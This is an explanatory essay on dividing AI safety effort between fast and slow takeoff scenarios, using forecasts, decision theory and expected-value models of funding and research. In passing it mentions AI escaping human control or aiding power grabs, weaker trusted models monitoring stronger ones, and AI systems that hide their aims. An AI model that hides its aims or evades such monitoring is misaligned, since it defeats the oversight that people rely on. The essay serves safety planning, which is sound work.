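# Allocating the AI safety field's effort across takeoff scenarios

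## Takeoff speed, timelines and the resources being divided

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding top human experts. Published estimates of its length range from a few months to more than ten years. This matters to the AI safety field, the loose community of researchers, charities, company teams and officials who try to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control or helping a few people seize power. The field has limited money and few trained people, and work that is useful in one kind of takeoff can be nearly useless in another. For example, the value of funding doctoral students depends on whether they graduate in time, and a campaign for emergency government powers over AI companies needs officials to see the emergency coming.

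### Where a takeoff starts and stops

In the classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff is the time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence far outstrips people. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra repeats that definition in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) and complains that both endpoints are vague. Two people can agree on "a two-year takeoff" and have quite different machines in mind at the start and finish.

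The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress built by a small forecasting group, replaces the two loose terms with five narrower milestones. The milestones rely on the idea of research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all of a leading AI company's coding, so that the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
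| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Automate AI research entirely, with research taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

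On this ladder, a takeoff runs from either the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on the definition, to ASI. The last two rows concern general ability, which the simulation derives only very roughly from research ability.

The choice of starting point can change a takeoff forecast a good deal. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) gives about a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to perform all of them in less than a year. When takeoff is instead measured from 20% to all of the tasks in AI research, the chance falls to about 10%. Davidson's view of the technology is the same in both cases. AI research is likely to be automated ahead of the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it will already be doing more than 20%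 of AI research, and progress will have sped up.

Davidson also separates a capabilities takeoff (how fast AI improves) from an impact takeoff (how fast AI changes some part of the world). Regulation, caution and ordinary delays in adopting new technology slow impact much more than capabilities. Cotra prefers to measure impact, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, would fit into one calendar year.

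### Two takeoffs from one date

Suppose an AI company fully automates its research in January 2028. The preparations needed would depend heavily on how quickly its systems then improved. Superintelligence could arrive nine months later, before the November 2028 US presidential election, or nine years later, in January 2037. By that later date, the United States would have held three presidential elections, and a student who began a doctorate in 2028 could be running a research group.

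Cotra runs a similar exercise that starts in mid-2028 with AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, then takes only months or even days to produce technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but this requires automated factories and chip production as well as software, so the world becomes unrecognizable over years. Many sceptics of catastrophic risk expect no takeoff at all, with AI either speeding up research modestly or only keeping it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that these different expectations explain much of today's disagreement about risk among people who agree that something called AGI is close.

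Published scenarios cover a similar range. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, goes from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027 (summarized in Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In the group's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, the US and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this later scenario but does not predict it. A takeoff's length depends partly on what governments and companies decide, so a forecast needs to state what it assumes about them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

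### Why short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together

Timelines are beliefs about when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast change happens after that. The two are logically independent, but most models and arguments link them.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons to expect an earlier takeoff to be faster. First, AI can speed up its own development through three feedback loops: better software, better chip design and greater chip production. A company can put a better algorithm to use quickly, while a new chip factory takes years to build. AI will probably automate the faster loops first, so an early takeoff is likely to be driven by better software, while a late one is more likely to depend on new factories. Second, if each improvement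 in AI is harder to find than the last, researchers take longer to reach the point where takeoff begins, and the AI systems that take over from them also improve more slowly.

Some arithmetic shows how strongly that difficulty matters. The AI Futures Project tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. Let the first doubling of uplift after full automation take T months, and let each later doubling take b times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

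T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) months.

If T is three months (a value chosen only for illustration), ten doublings take a little under ten months when b is 0.7, about the value behind *AI 2027*. They take about six and a half years when b is 1.2. An observer who saw only the first three months could not tell the two cases apart. The 1.2 is the newer model's median case when only research taste improves. In the full simulation, growing supplies of computing power (compute) and better automated coding shorten the six and a half years.

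The same simulation gives a rough estimate of how strongly takeoff speed is linked to timelines. Across all its runs, 17% have a b below 0.7, but the share is 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger version of the Automated Coder) arrives in 2027. Part of this increase comes from the structure of the model, where some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. But the modellers also specified that the speed at which AI gets better at coding and the speed at which it gains research taste should vary together, so the increase partly reflects their own judgement. In a different model, Davidson found that lowering the compute needed to train AGI both brings AGI closer and makes a fast takeoff more likely. Cutting the median estimate of that compute from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations, with 2020 algorithms, raised the chance of a takeoff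 under a year from about 25% to about 40%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's simulation, is not sure that the link is right. If AGI takes a long time to arrive, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods that work will probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for sudden improvement. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) makes a related argument, reconstructing OpenAI's reasoning without fully endorsing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant". The reasoning is that an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that a new method could exploit at once, and that a handful of Western companies could agree to go slowly more easily than the larger and more international group likely to follow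 them.

The disagreement seems to be about what limits AI progress. If the missing piece is a new idea, hardware keeps accumulating until someone finds it and can run it at once, so a later arrival means a faster takeoff. If progress comes from more compute and many small improvements, no unused hardware builds up, and takeoff is slower the later it comes. More modelling supports the second view, but Kokotajlo trusts even this model less on takeoff than on timelines, because so few people have studied takeoff.

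Much of the literature on how to divide the field's effort is about timelines. Forethought compares worlds in which full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and treats takeoff speed only as a likely consequence of the date. Its advice for the 2035 world therefore does not necessarily apply to a slow takeoff. Nearly two thirds of the AI Futures Project's runs with a 2027 arrival lack the strong acceleration of *AI 2027*, so assuming that short timelines mean a fast takeoff would be wrong for most of them. That assumption also overlooks an early start with a long takeoff, which gives the field little time to prepare but plenty of time to react, and a late start with a sudden takeoff, which does the reverse.

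### What there is to divide, and who divides it

Foundations and individual donors make most decisions about grant money, and governments fund some research too. Money is the easiest resource to store because a foundation can invest it now and spend it five years later, but it is harder to spend well. Forethought doubts that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before a 2027 arrival of advanced AI, because it takes time to grow new projects and train new researchers.

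Researchers decide how their time is spent by choosing their careers, and companies, universities and nonprofits decide by setting their tasks. Unused time can't be saved for later, but experience accumulates. People who have worked on safety for five years can train others, and work aimed at an early arrival of AGI builds a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes late.

AI companies (labs) control most of the compute for safety work. A foundation can rent chips, but not a model that a lab keeps to itself. Once AI does the research, the amount of labour available depends on compute. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder as a system that can replace all of a company's human coders while using 5% of the company's compute, and allows another 1% for research taste. A lab with such systems decides how much labour goes into safety when it allocates its compute.

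Political influence is the hardest of these resources to count. Advocates, donors and voters try to exert it, but legislators and officials decide the outcome. Some of it takes a decade to build. Forethought points out that backing a candidate for state office makes more sense if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidate may hold a more powerful office by then. Other influence may be greatest now. Many people in the safety community work at the leading labs or collaborate with them, and Forethought expects that access to shrink on longer timelines, as the field gets more crowded, governments take control of projects or China takes the lead.

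Converting one of these resources into another is slow, and some of the value is lost. A grant does not produce an experienced researcher within a year, or by itself make an official trust that researcher's advice. On a 2027 timeline, Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than funding. A longer takeoff could make it easier to turn money into skilled labor, because funders might have an extended period in which to hire AI systems that work at a human level and remain under human control. These systems would not need years of training, and an employer could run as many equally skilled copies as its budget allowed. In a nine-month takeoff, that period might end before a foundation had approved the grant. The field's effort is therefore not a single quantity, and a funder with large savings and a researcher with ten years' experience can have good reason to prepare for different scenarios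 even if they hold identical beliefs about takeoff.

### How safety work differs between sudden and gradual takeoff

The most obvious difference is that a slow takeoff gives more warning than a fast one. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear earlier in weaker commercial systems, and companies work on them for their own reasons. The safety field then has to guess which problems the companies will miss. A slow takeoff also gives researchers time to experiment on very powerful systems and learn from failures, and it gives governments time to draft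 rules for technology they can see in use. Capable AI can help with both the research and the rules. Several of the more promising safety methods use a weaker, trusted model to monitor or train a stronger one, and Forethought expects these methods to work less well when capabilities jump quickly. But a slow takeoff also gives rival companies and other governments time to build powerful systems of their own, and any of them may be careless, whereas a fast takeoff may involve only one company with a decisive lead.

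## Why a field would spread its effort instead of backing one scenario

Sudden and gradual takeoffs call for different safety work. Advice to prepare for both, rather than only the likelier one, often uses terms from investing. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017), for example, urged people working on AI safety to hedge their bets. Diversification means dividing resources between options that succeed under different conditions. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average, because losing everything hurts them more than doubling their money helps.

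A donor who wants the greatest expected good has no reason to spread money just to make the result steadier. Expected good is the sum of the good done in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. If a dollar spent on slow takeoff always does more expected good than a dollar spent on fast takeoff, moving any money to fast takeoff lowers the total. The case for spreading effort therefore needs another premise.

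### Should donors avoid risk?

One argument for splitting effort denies that donors should maximize expected good. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which does either one or two units of good per $100. For a donor who maximizes expected good, splitting the money is worth exactly the average of giving it all to one charity and giving it all to the other, so it is never better than the better of those two options. But Buchak thinks it is also rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. In one of her examples, she counts an 80% chance of doing better than the minimum as 64%, and a 40% chance as 16%.

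Buchak's weights are the squares of the probabilities. Suppose the field has 100 units of effort and gives 30% credence to a fast takeoff and 70% to a slow one. Each unit does one unit of good in the scenario it was meant for and none in the other. Putting everything into slow takeoff does 70 units of expected good, with a 30% chance of achieving nothing. An even split does 50 units for certain. With Buchak's weights, the all-slow plan is worth only 49 (0.7² × 100), and the even split is the best plan. This reasoning suits takeoff unusually well, because Buchak finds hedging most attractive when one project succeeds only if the other fails.

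The cautious choice gives up 20 units of expected good. Snowden, in *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. A reader's comment on *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, an online essay, illustrates why. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or be certain of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Both people would prefer the first option, which gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%, but a sufficiently risk-averse donor would pick the second. That caution doesn't seem to benefit anyone, so risk aversion is a poor reason to divide the field's effort.

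### Dividing 100 units when returns diminish

Diminishing returns are a much better reason to spread effort. In the example above, returns were constant and equal in the two scenarios, so a donor maximizing expected good would give all 100 units to slow takeoff. They would still do so at 51% credence in slow takeoff, but would give all 100 units to fast takeoff if that credence fell to 49%.

Now suppose that the good done in each scenario grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort does only twice the good. If F units go to fast takeoff and S to slow takeoff, the expected good is

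0.3√F + 0.7√S, with F + S = 100.

The first unit given to fast takeoff adds 0.30. The hundredth unit given to slow takeoff adds only 0.035, so the field gains by moving it. It should keep moving effort until one more unit would do the same expected good on either side:

0.3 / (2√F) = 0.7 / (2√S).

This gives S/F = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, so about 15.5 units go to fast takeoff and 84.5 to slow takeoff. The expected good is 7.62, compared with 7.00 if everything goes to slow takeoff and 7.50 if the field splits its effort 30 to 70 to match its credences.

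The rule that marginal value must be equal also holds for other curves, except that a scenario should get nothing if even its first unit of effort does less expected good than the last unit spent elsewhere. The split depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, and guesses about this differ. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), guessed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that in causes such as AI risk, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable as $1 million, which implies that returns diminish much more slowly. Neither guess was about takeoff, but fitting a curve of the same general type to each shows how much the split depends on them.

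| How returns diminish | Units for fast takeoff | Units for slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 times the effort does 300 times the good (Tomasik's lower figure) | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| 100 times the effort does 10 times the good (square root) | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| 10 times the effort does twice the good (Karnofsky) | 22.9 | 77.1 |

The logarithmic curves used in several models of AI safety work diminish faster still.

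Returns can also increase at first. Tomasik points out that seed money may determine whether a small project gets started. If work on fast takeoff achieved nothing until it had, say, 60 units, and then followed the square-root curve, the field would do better to put everything into slow takeoff. If the threshold were 20 units, the field should still put enough into fast takeoff to cross it. Anyone who proposes a small hedge therefore needs to show that a small effort can accomplish something by itself.

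The field's best split also depends on how much work outsiders will do. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for more work on an early arrival of AI, because if AI comes late, many more people will have worked on safety by then and an extra unit of work today adds less. Something similar may apply to a slow takeoff, when companies and governments are likely to do some of the work. If outsiders will add 100 equally useful units to slow takeoff, the field's best contribution to fast takeoff doubles to 31 units. If they will add about 545, the field should put all its effort into fast takeoff, despite thinking it the less likely scenario. The world's total effort would still be spread across both scenarios.

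### Disagreement, learning and skills

Disagreement among informed people about takeoff does not by itself justify spreading the field's effort, though staking everything on one side's view may seem arrogant. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement between experts should leave everyone with a wide spread of credences about when transformative AI will arrive. But a field with a wide spread of credences can still do best by backing one scenario. If half the field gives fast takeoff a 10% chance and the other half gives it 50%, the average is 30%, and with constant returns all the effort still goes to slow takeoff.

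Disagreement alone would lead the field to split its effort only if the field refused to average the differing credences. Suppose it treats every credence in fast takeoff from 10% to 60% as reasonable and judges each plan by the credence least favourable to that plan. With constant returns, putting all effort into slow takeoff could then produce as little as 40 units of expected good, while an even split produces 50 at any credence, so the field would prefer the split. Buchak calls this preference ambiguity aversion. It makes the choice depend on the most pessimistic estimate, however few people hold it, which is hard to defend when the range itself is a guess.

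Disagreement can also make a field look well hedged when nobody chose that division of effort. Suppose the 10% camp and the 50% camp each control 50 units and face square-root returns. The first wants the field as a whole to spend about 1 unit on fast takeoff, and the second wants it to spend 50. Each camp sees what the other is doing and tries to move the total towards its own ideal, so the first spends everything on slow takeoff and the second spends everything on fast. The field ends up split evenly, although it would have put only 15.5 units into fast takeoff if it had acted on the average credence.

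Another reason for a donor to spread money is to learn. Tomasik recommends funding many small projects, including some that look second-best, because their results show where to spend more later. Karnofsky similarly notes that a funder with staff already working in several areas can expand quickly in any of them if it changes its mind. Spreading money works well for finding out which research methods or organizations are good. It works less well for finding out how fast takeoff will be, because Ord expects uncertainty about the arrival of transformative AI to last until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses remain possible. If takeoff lasts nine months, a funder that discovers this in the third month has little time to act on it. Funders therefore have reason to keep some people ready for a fast takeoff, since a slow one leaves more time to recruit.

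People's skills limit how closely the field can follow any formula. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay mainly for people early in their careers, says that credentials, contacts and reputation tie people to a specialty, and that a community can diversify through members who each specialize. A specialist in Chinese AI policy who moves to emergency planning inside a US lab may contribute much less for several years. This is a reason not to reshuffle existing staff every time credences change, but new recruits and grants can still go wherever they add most. The essay also warns that specialists are prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, so an organization's claim that its staff can't move deserves some scepticism.

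### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy gave the best-known defence of spreading a budget between incompatible beliefs. Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, whether about facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty, that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy estimated at the time that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't matter. A funder that weights such estimates by its confidence in each worldview will usually end up giving everything to one cause. Open Philanthropy instead chose to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, without committing to equal shares.

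Karnofsky himself raised the objection that spreading effort gives up expected value. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, and if one worldview looks thousands of times better than the others, even a small chance that it is right can justify backing it alone. Part of his answer was diminishing returns. His example has ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and assumes that ten times the money does twice the good. If a standard grant to an ordinary worldview does X good, one grant to each worldview does 5X + 9X = 14X, while ten grants to the best one do only 2 × 5X = 10X. On these assumptions, backing only the best worldview does more good once it is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

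In a second version, the funder has misjudged some worldviews. One is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but the funder doesn't know which. Spreading the money does at least 1,008X of good, compared with about 208X for backing the worldview that looks best. This result depends on diminishing returns as well as uncertainty. If ten times the money did ten times the good, backing the apparent best would do about 1,040X and narrowly beat spreading.

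The other main argument was about fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use their money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that anyone who ends up with a vast fortune should also support the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. This argument has some appeal when people disagree about the moral importance of animals, since there may be no common unit for comparing the results. It has much less appeal when two groups want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree about how soon it might come, because fairness is owed to people and doesn't entitle each forecast to a share of the budget.

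Fixed shares also have a practical drawback. Nuño Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), considers a funder that gives each area the same amount every year. Suppose that one year brings excellent proposals for fast takeoff and weak ones for slow takeoff, and the next year brings the reverse. The funder could achieve more in both areas by moving money to fast takeoff in the first year and moving the same amount back in the second. Sempere would rather estimate the relative value of projects and equalize marginal value across areas and years. He admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes. Fixed shares also protect an unpopular area from a funder's overconfident guesses. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, is content to trust philosophical arguments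 a little less when they recommend going all in. But funders can compare takeoff projects in a common unit, such as the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, more easily than they can compare the welfare of hens with that of people. The case for permanently dividing a safety budget between fast and slow takeoff is therefore weaker than the case for Open Philanthropy's original policy.

### The whole field and one small donor

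Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to individuals giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* explains that donors as a group need to support a diverse set of charities, but each donor can help most by giving everything to the most underfunded one. The same logic applies within AI safety. Suppose the field has put 5 units into fast takeoff and 45 into slow takeoff, with the same credences and square-root returns as before. Another unit would add 0.064 to expected good in fast takeoff and 0.052 in slow takeoff. A donor with one unit should give all of it to fast takeoff, because a gift that small hardly changes either figure. Even Buchak's cautious donor will often do the same, since giving only to the neglected side hedges everyone else's bet.

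Now suppose 50 such donors look at the same figures and give at the same time. Each correctly sees that fast takeoff has the largest gap, so all 50 units go there, leaving fast takeoff with 55 units and slow takeoff with 45. Expected good is then 6.92, less than the 7.00 the field would have achieved by spending all 100 units on slow takeoff. The best split of the new money would have been about 10.5 units for fast takeoff and 39.5 for slow.

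*Dialogue on donation splitting*, an online exchange, discusses the problem of small donors making similar choices. In its example, 1,000 people each have $1,000, and the best division of the total is $700,000 to one charity and $300,000 to another. Each donor could give $700 and $300, or they could take turns giving while watching a running total. Splitting is easier when there is no running total, but one of the two participants objects that a donor who knows the others won't split does more good by filling the gap they leave. A commenter adds that donors can respond to one another within the year, and that large funders can top up charities that fall short. After some rough estimates, one participant came to think the problem was small-to-medium rather than medium-to-large.

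Gaps in coverage may be a bigger problem for takeoff, because a large funder can correct a shortage of money within months, but not a shortage of trained people. The gaps are also hard to see, since projects rarely state which takeoff they assume. Ord suspects that people already working on the AI transition lean heavily towards an early arrival, perhaps more than hedging would justify, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything the community is doing. A donor who faces the same uncertainty can give to a fund whose staff see many applications and track what others support, although this makes more of the field depend on the same few people's judgement.

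### Specialized projects and projects meant for every takeoff

A field can cover both scenarios with separate projects for each or with projects meant to be useful in either. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards separate efforts for an early and a late arrival of AI, rather than a single strategy for both. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* likewise suggests that governments could require AI companies to have different plans for different takeoff speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead recommends investments that are useful across scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research.

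The equal-marginal-value rule gives a way to compare general-purpose and specialized work. Suppose a unit of general-purpose work does a fraction f of the good that a unit of specialized work would do in a fast takeoff, and a fraction s in a slow one. If the field has divided its specialized work so that the last unit for each scenario does the same expected good, a general-purpose unit does f + s times that amount. It is worth choosing only if f + s is greater than 1. A project that is 60% as good as specialized work in both scenarios is therefore worth choosing, but one that is 40% as good in both is not, even though it helps in either scenario.

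Evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, are too broad a category to call robust, although people often describe them as useful in any scenario. In a slow takeoff, researchers can revise their tests with each generation of systems, and officials can write the results into rules. In a nine-month takeoff, a test helps only if it already exists, runs quickly enough to keep up with new systems, and reaches someone with the power to pause development. An international standard that takes three years to negotiate would do almost nothing in a takeoff that fast. To use illustrative figures, even if the standard were 90% as useful as the best specialized work in a slow takeoff, its total would be 0.9, too low to count as robust. An automated set of tests already running inside a lab might be 70% as useful in a slow takeoff and 50% as useful in a fast one, for a total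 of 1.2. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many of the preparations it describes may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines.

Being ready early seems to matter more than being general. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that, because timelines are uncertain, developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if AGI came soon. A project can apply this by producing a crude but usable version first and improving it as time allows.

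Slow work can be worth doing even if transformative AI might arrive before it has much effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that transformative AI has roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. In that case the book would come too late, but this risk lowers its expected value by only a fifth. The book would still be a better choice than a project that was sure to finish in time but did half as much good.

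## Expected-value models for dividing effort between scenarios

To apply the equal-marginal-value rule to a real budget, a funder has to estimate how likely each takeoff is, how much is at stake in it, how much difference safety work can make, and how much work other people will do. A simple model combines these estimates by letting the value of work in each scenario rise with the logarithm of total effort. The funder divides its budget B to maximize

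W₁ log(O₁ + X₁) + W₂ log(O₂ + X₂), with X₁ + X₂ = B.

Subscript 1 marks a fast takeoff and subscript 2 a slow one. X is the funder's own effort and O is everyone else's. The weight W is the scenario's probability times the value at stake times tractability, which here means how much a given proportional increase in effort improves the outcome.

One more unit spent on fast takeoff adds W₁ / (O₁ + X₁). Setting this equal to the corresponding figure for slow takeoff gives

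(O₁ + X₁) / (O₂ + X₂) = W₁ / W₂.

Total effort, including other people's, should therefore be proportional to the weights. The funder's own contribution to fast takeoff makes up the shortfall:

X₁ = W₁ / (W₁ + W₂) × (B + O₁ + O₂) − O₁.

If this comes out negative, the funder gives fast takeoff nothing. If it exceeds B, fast takeoff gets the whole budget.

Suppose the funder has 100 units of effort, and others supply 20 units for a fast takeoff and 180 for a slow one. The funder's credences are 30% for fast and 70% for slow, and stakes and tractability are the same in both. Total effort is 300 units, so fast takeoff should have 90 and slow takeoff 210. The funder therefore gives 70 to fast and 30 to slow, even though it considers slow takeoff more than twice as likely. If work on fast takeoff is half as tractable, the weights become 0.15 and 0.70. Fast takeoff should then have about 53 units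 in total, so the funder gives about 33 to fast and 67 to slow.

The funder's split is this sensitive because its budget is only a third of the total, so raising fast takeoff's share of the total by one percentage point means shifting three percentage points of the funder's budget. With equal stakes and tractability, the funder gives fast takeoff nothing when credence in fast takeoff is below about 7% and everything when it is above 40%.

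### Why a logarithm

The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard a problem is. Suppose the work needed to solve a safety problem is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 units, so that it is equally likely to fall between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Raising effort from 10 units to 100 adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same amount but takes a hundred times as much extra work.

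If a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude instead of three, each tenfold increase in effort adds only a sixth to the chance of success rather than a third, so the problem is half as tractable. Cotton-Barratt leaves tractability out of the simpler versions of the 2015 models because even quite different beliefs about difficulty change the answer only by a factor of about two. But some problems may have no solution that the field can deliver in time. If there is an even chance that nobody in charge would act on safety research during a nine-month takeoff, tractability halves again.

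A whole field can also have roughly logarithmic returns if it contains many different problems and people solve the easiest ones first. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially, as expected with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt also cautions that returns may be higher than logarithmic at the very start of a field and lower near its end. One count of leading contributors to scientific fields fitted a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones.

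If the example used a square root instead of the logarithm, with everything else unchanged, the funder should give about 27 units to fast takeoff and 73 to slow. AI safety is a young field, and work on particular kinds of takeoff is younger still, so there is little evidence on which curve fits safety work. The logarithm also makes the first unit of effort appear infinitely valuable when nobody else works on a scenario, so a modeller needs to assume some minimum of outside effort before using the formula.

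### Early and late AI: the 2015 estimates

Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns to compare safety work for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with safety work for such AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). The comparison leaves out futures with no such AI within 70 years, since current safety work probably matters less in them.

One of the two models estimates the direct value of a little extra work, supposing that it doesn't affect how much work anyone else does. The value of work on the soon case relative to the later case is

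p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

The p terms are probabilities. The n terms account for nearsightedness, meaning that work is less relevant when researchers can't yet see what form the problem will take. The r terms are the total effort each problem will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. The ratio of the r terms is inverted because an extra unit of effort adds less when the total is larger.

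The other model makes the opposite assumption about growth. Work attracts more people and money, so adding 1% to everything done so far on a problem makes the total 1% larger ever after. The relative value becomes

p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon),

where h is the work people have already done. Future effort drops out, because with logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total.

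Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates of the ratios.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past effort, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

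Using the medians, the ratio for direct value is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on an early arrival is about three times as valuable as extra work on a late one. In the growth model, the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on an early one.

An example shows where the fivefold gap comes from. Suppose people have done 10 units of work on the soon case and 30 on the later one, and the totals will reach 100 and 1,000 by the time AI arrives. Each unit added now to the soon case then grows into 10, while each unit added to the later case grows into 33 because it has decades longer to attract more work. Growth therefore favours work on the later case by a factor of 3.3. The growth model also leaves out nearsightedness, which had favoured the soon case by a factor of 1.5, so the combined shift towards the later case is about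 fivefold.

Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The growth model probably favours late scenarios too much, because it assumes that work on them grows exponentially for decades without levelling off. He concluded only that the value of work on early and late scenarios does not differ by several orders of magnitude, and that people preparing for a late arrival should concentrate on bringing others into the field.

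Even that depends on which researcher's guesses one uses. Combining all the lowest estimates gives a direct-value ratio of 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. The median probability ratio is also out of date. "Soon" meant before about 2035, and many forecasters now consider that period more likely than the later one. Raising only this ratio, from 0.22 to 1, would make both models favour early AI, by factors of 15 and 3.

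### Applying the models to takeoff speed

A takeoff forecast can directly supply a new probability ratio. Credences of 30% in fast takeoff and 70% in slow takeoff give a fast-to-slow ratio of 0.43. The other ratios need new estimates, because slow and late takeoffs differ in who does the work and when.

The total effort each scenario would receive is likely to matter most. In an early essay on takeoff, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that a slow takeoff would make the danger plain to the public and might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. They concluded that technical safety research should generally focus on fast takeoff, where an extra unit of work adds to a much smaller total. With a 30% credence in fast takeoff, 70% in slow takeoff, and today's work equally relevant to both, the direct-value model favours work on fast takeoff if a slow one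 would bring more than 2.3 times as much total effort. If it would bring a hundred times as much, work on fast takeoff is about 43 times as valuable.

That last figure is very sensitive to uncertainty about the amount of future work. When that amount is uncertain, the calculation should average its inverse, as Cotton-Barratt notes, and the result depends heavily on the low cases. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much effort as a fast one and a 20% chance that it brings no more, perhaps because governments and the public get used to each new system and never become alarmed. The advantage of fast takeoff then falls from 43 to about 2. The calculation should also count only effort on the same problem. Companies might spend huge sums on stopping chatbots from giving dangerous advice but add little to research on AI systems that hide their aims. In that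 case, extra work on hidden aims would be worth about as much in a slow takeoff as in a fast one.

Nearsightedness also works differently. A fast and a slow takeoff could begin on the same day with the same AI system, so today's research might be equally relevant at the start of either. But a slow takeoff leaves time for several new generations of AI before superintelligence, and by then researchers will know much more about the systems they face. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected this knowledge to make later work several times as valuable, which is a reason to postpone more of the research aimed at a slow takeoff until the takeoff has begun.

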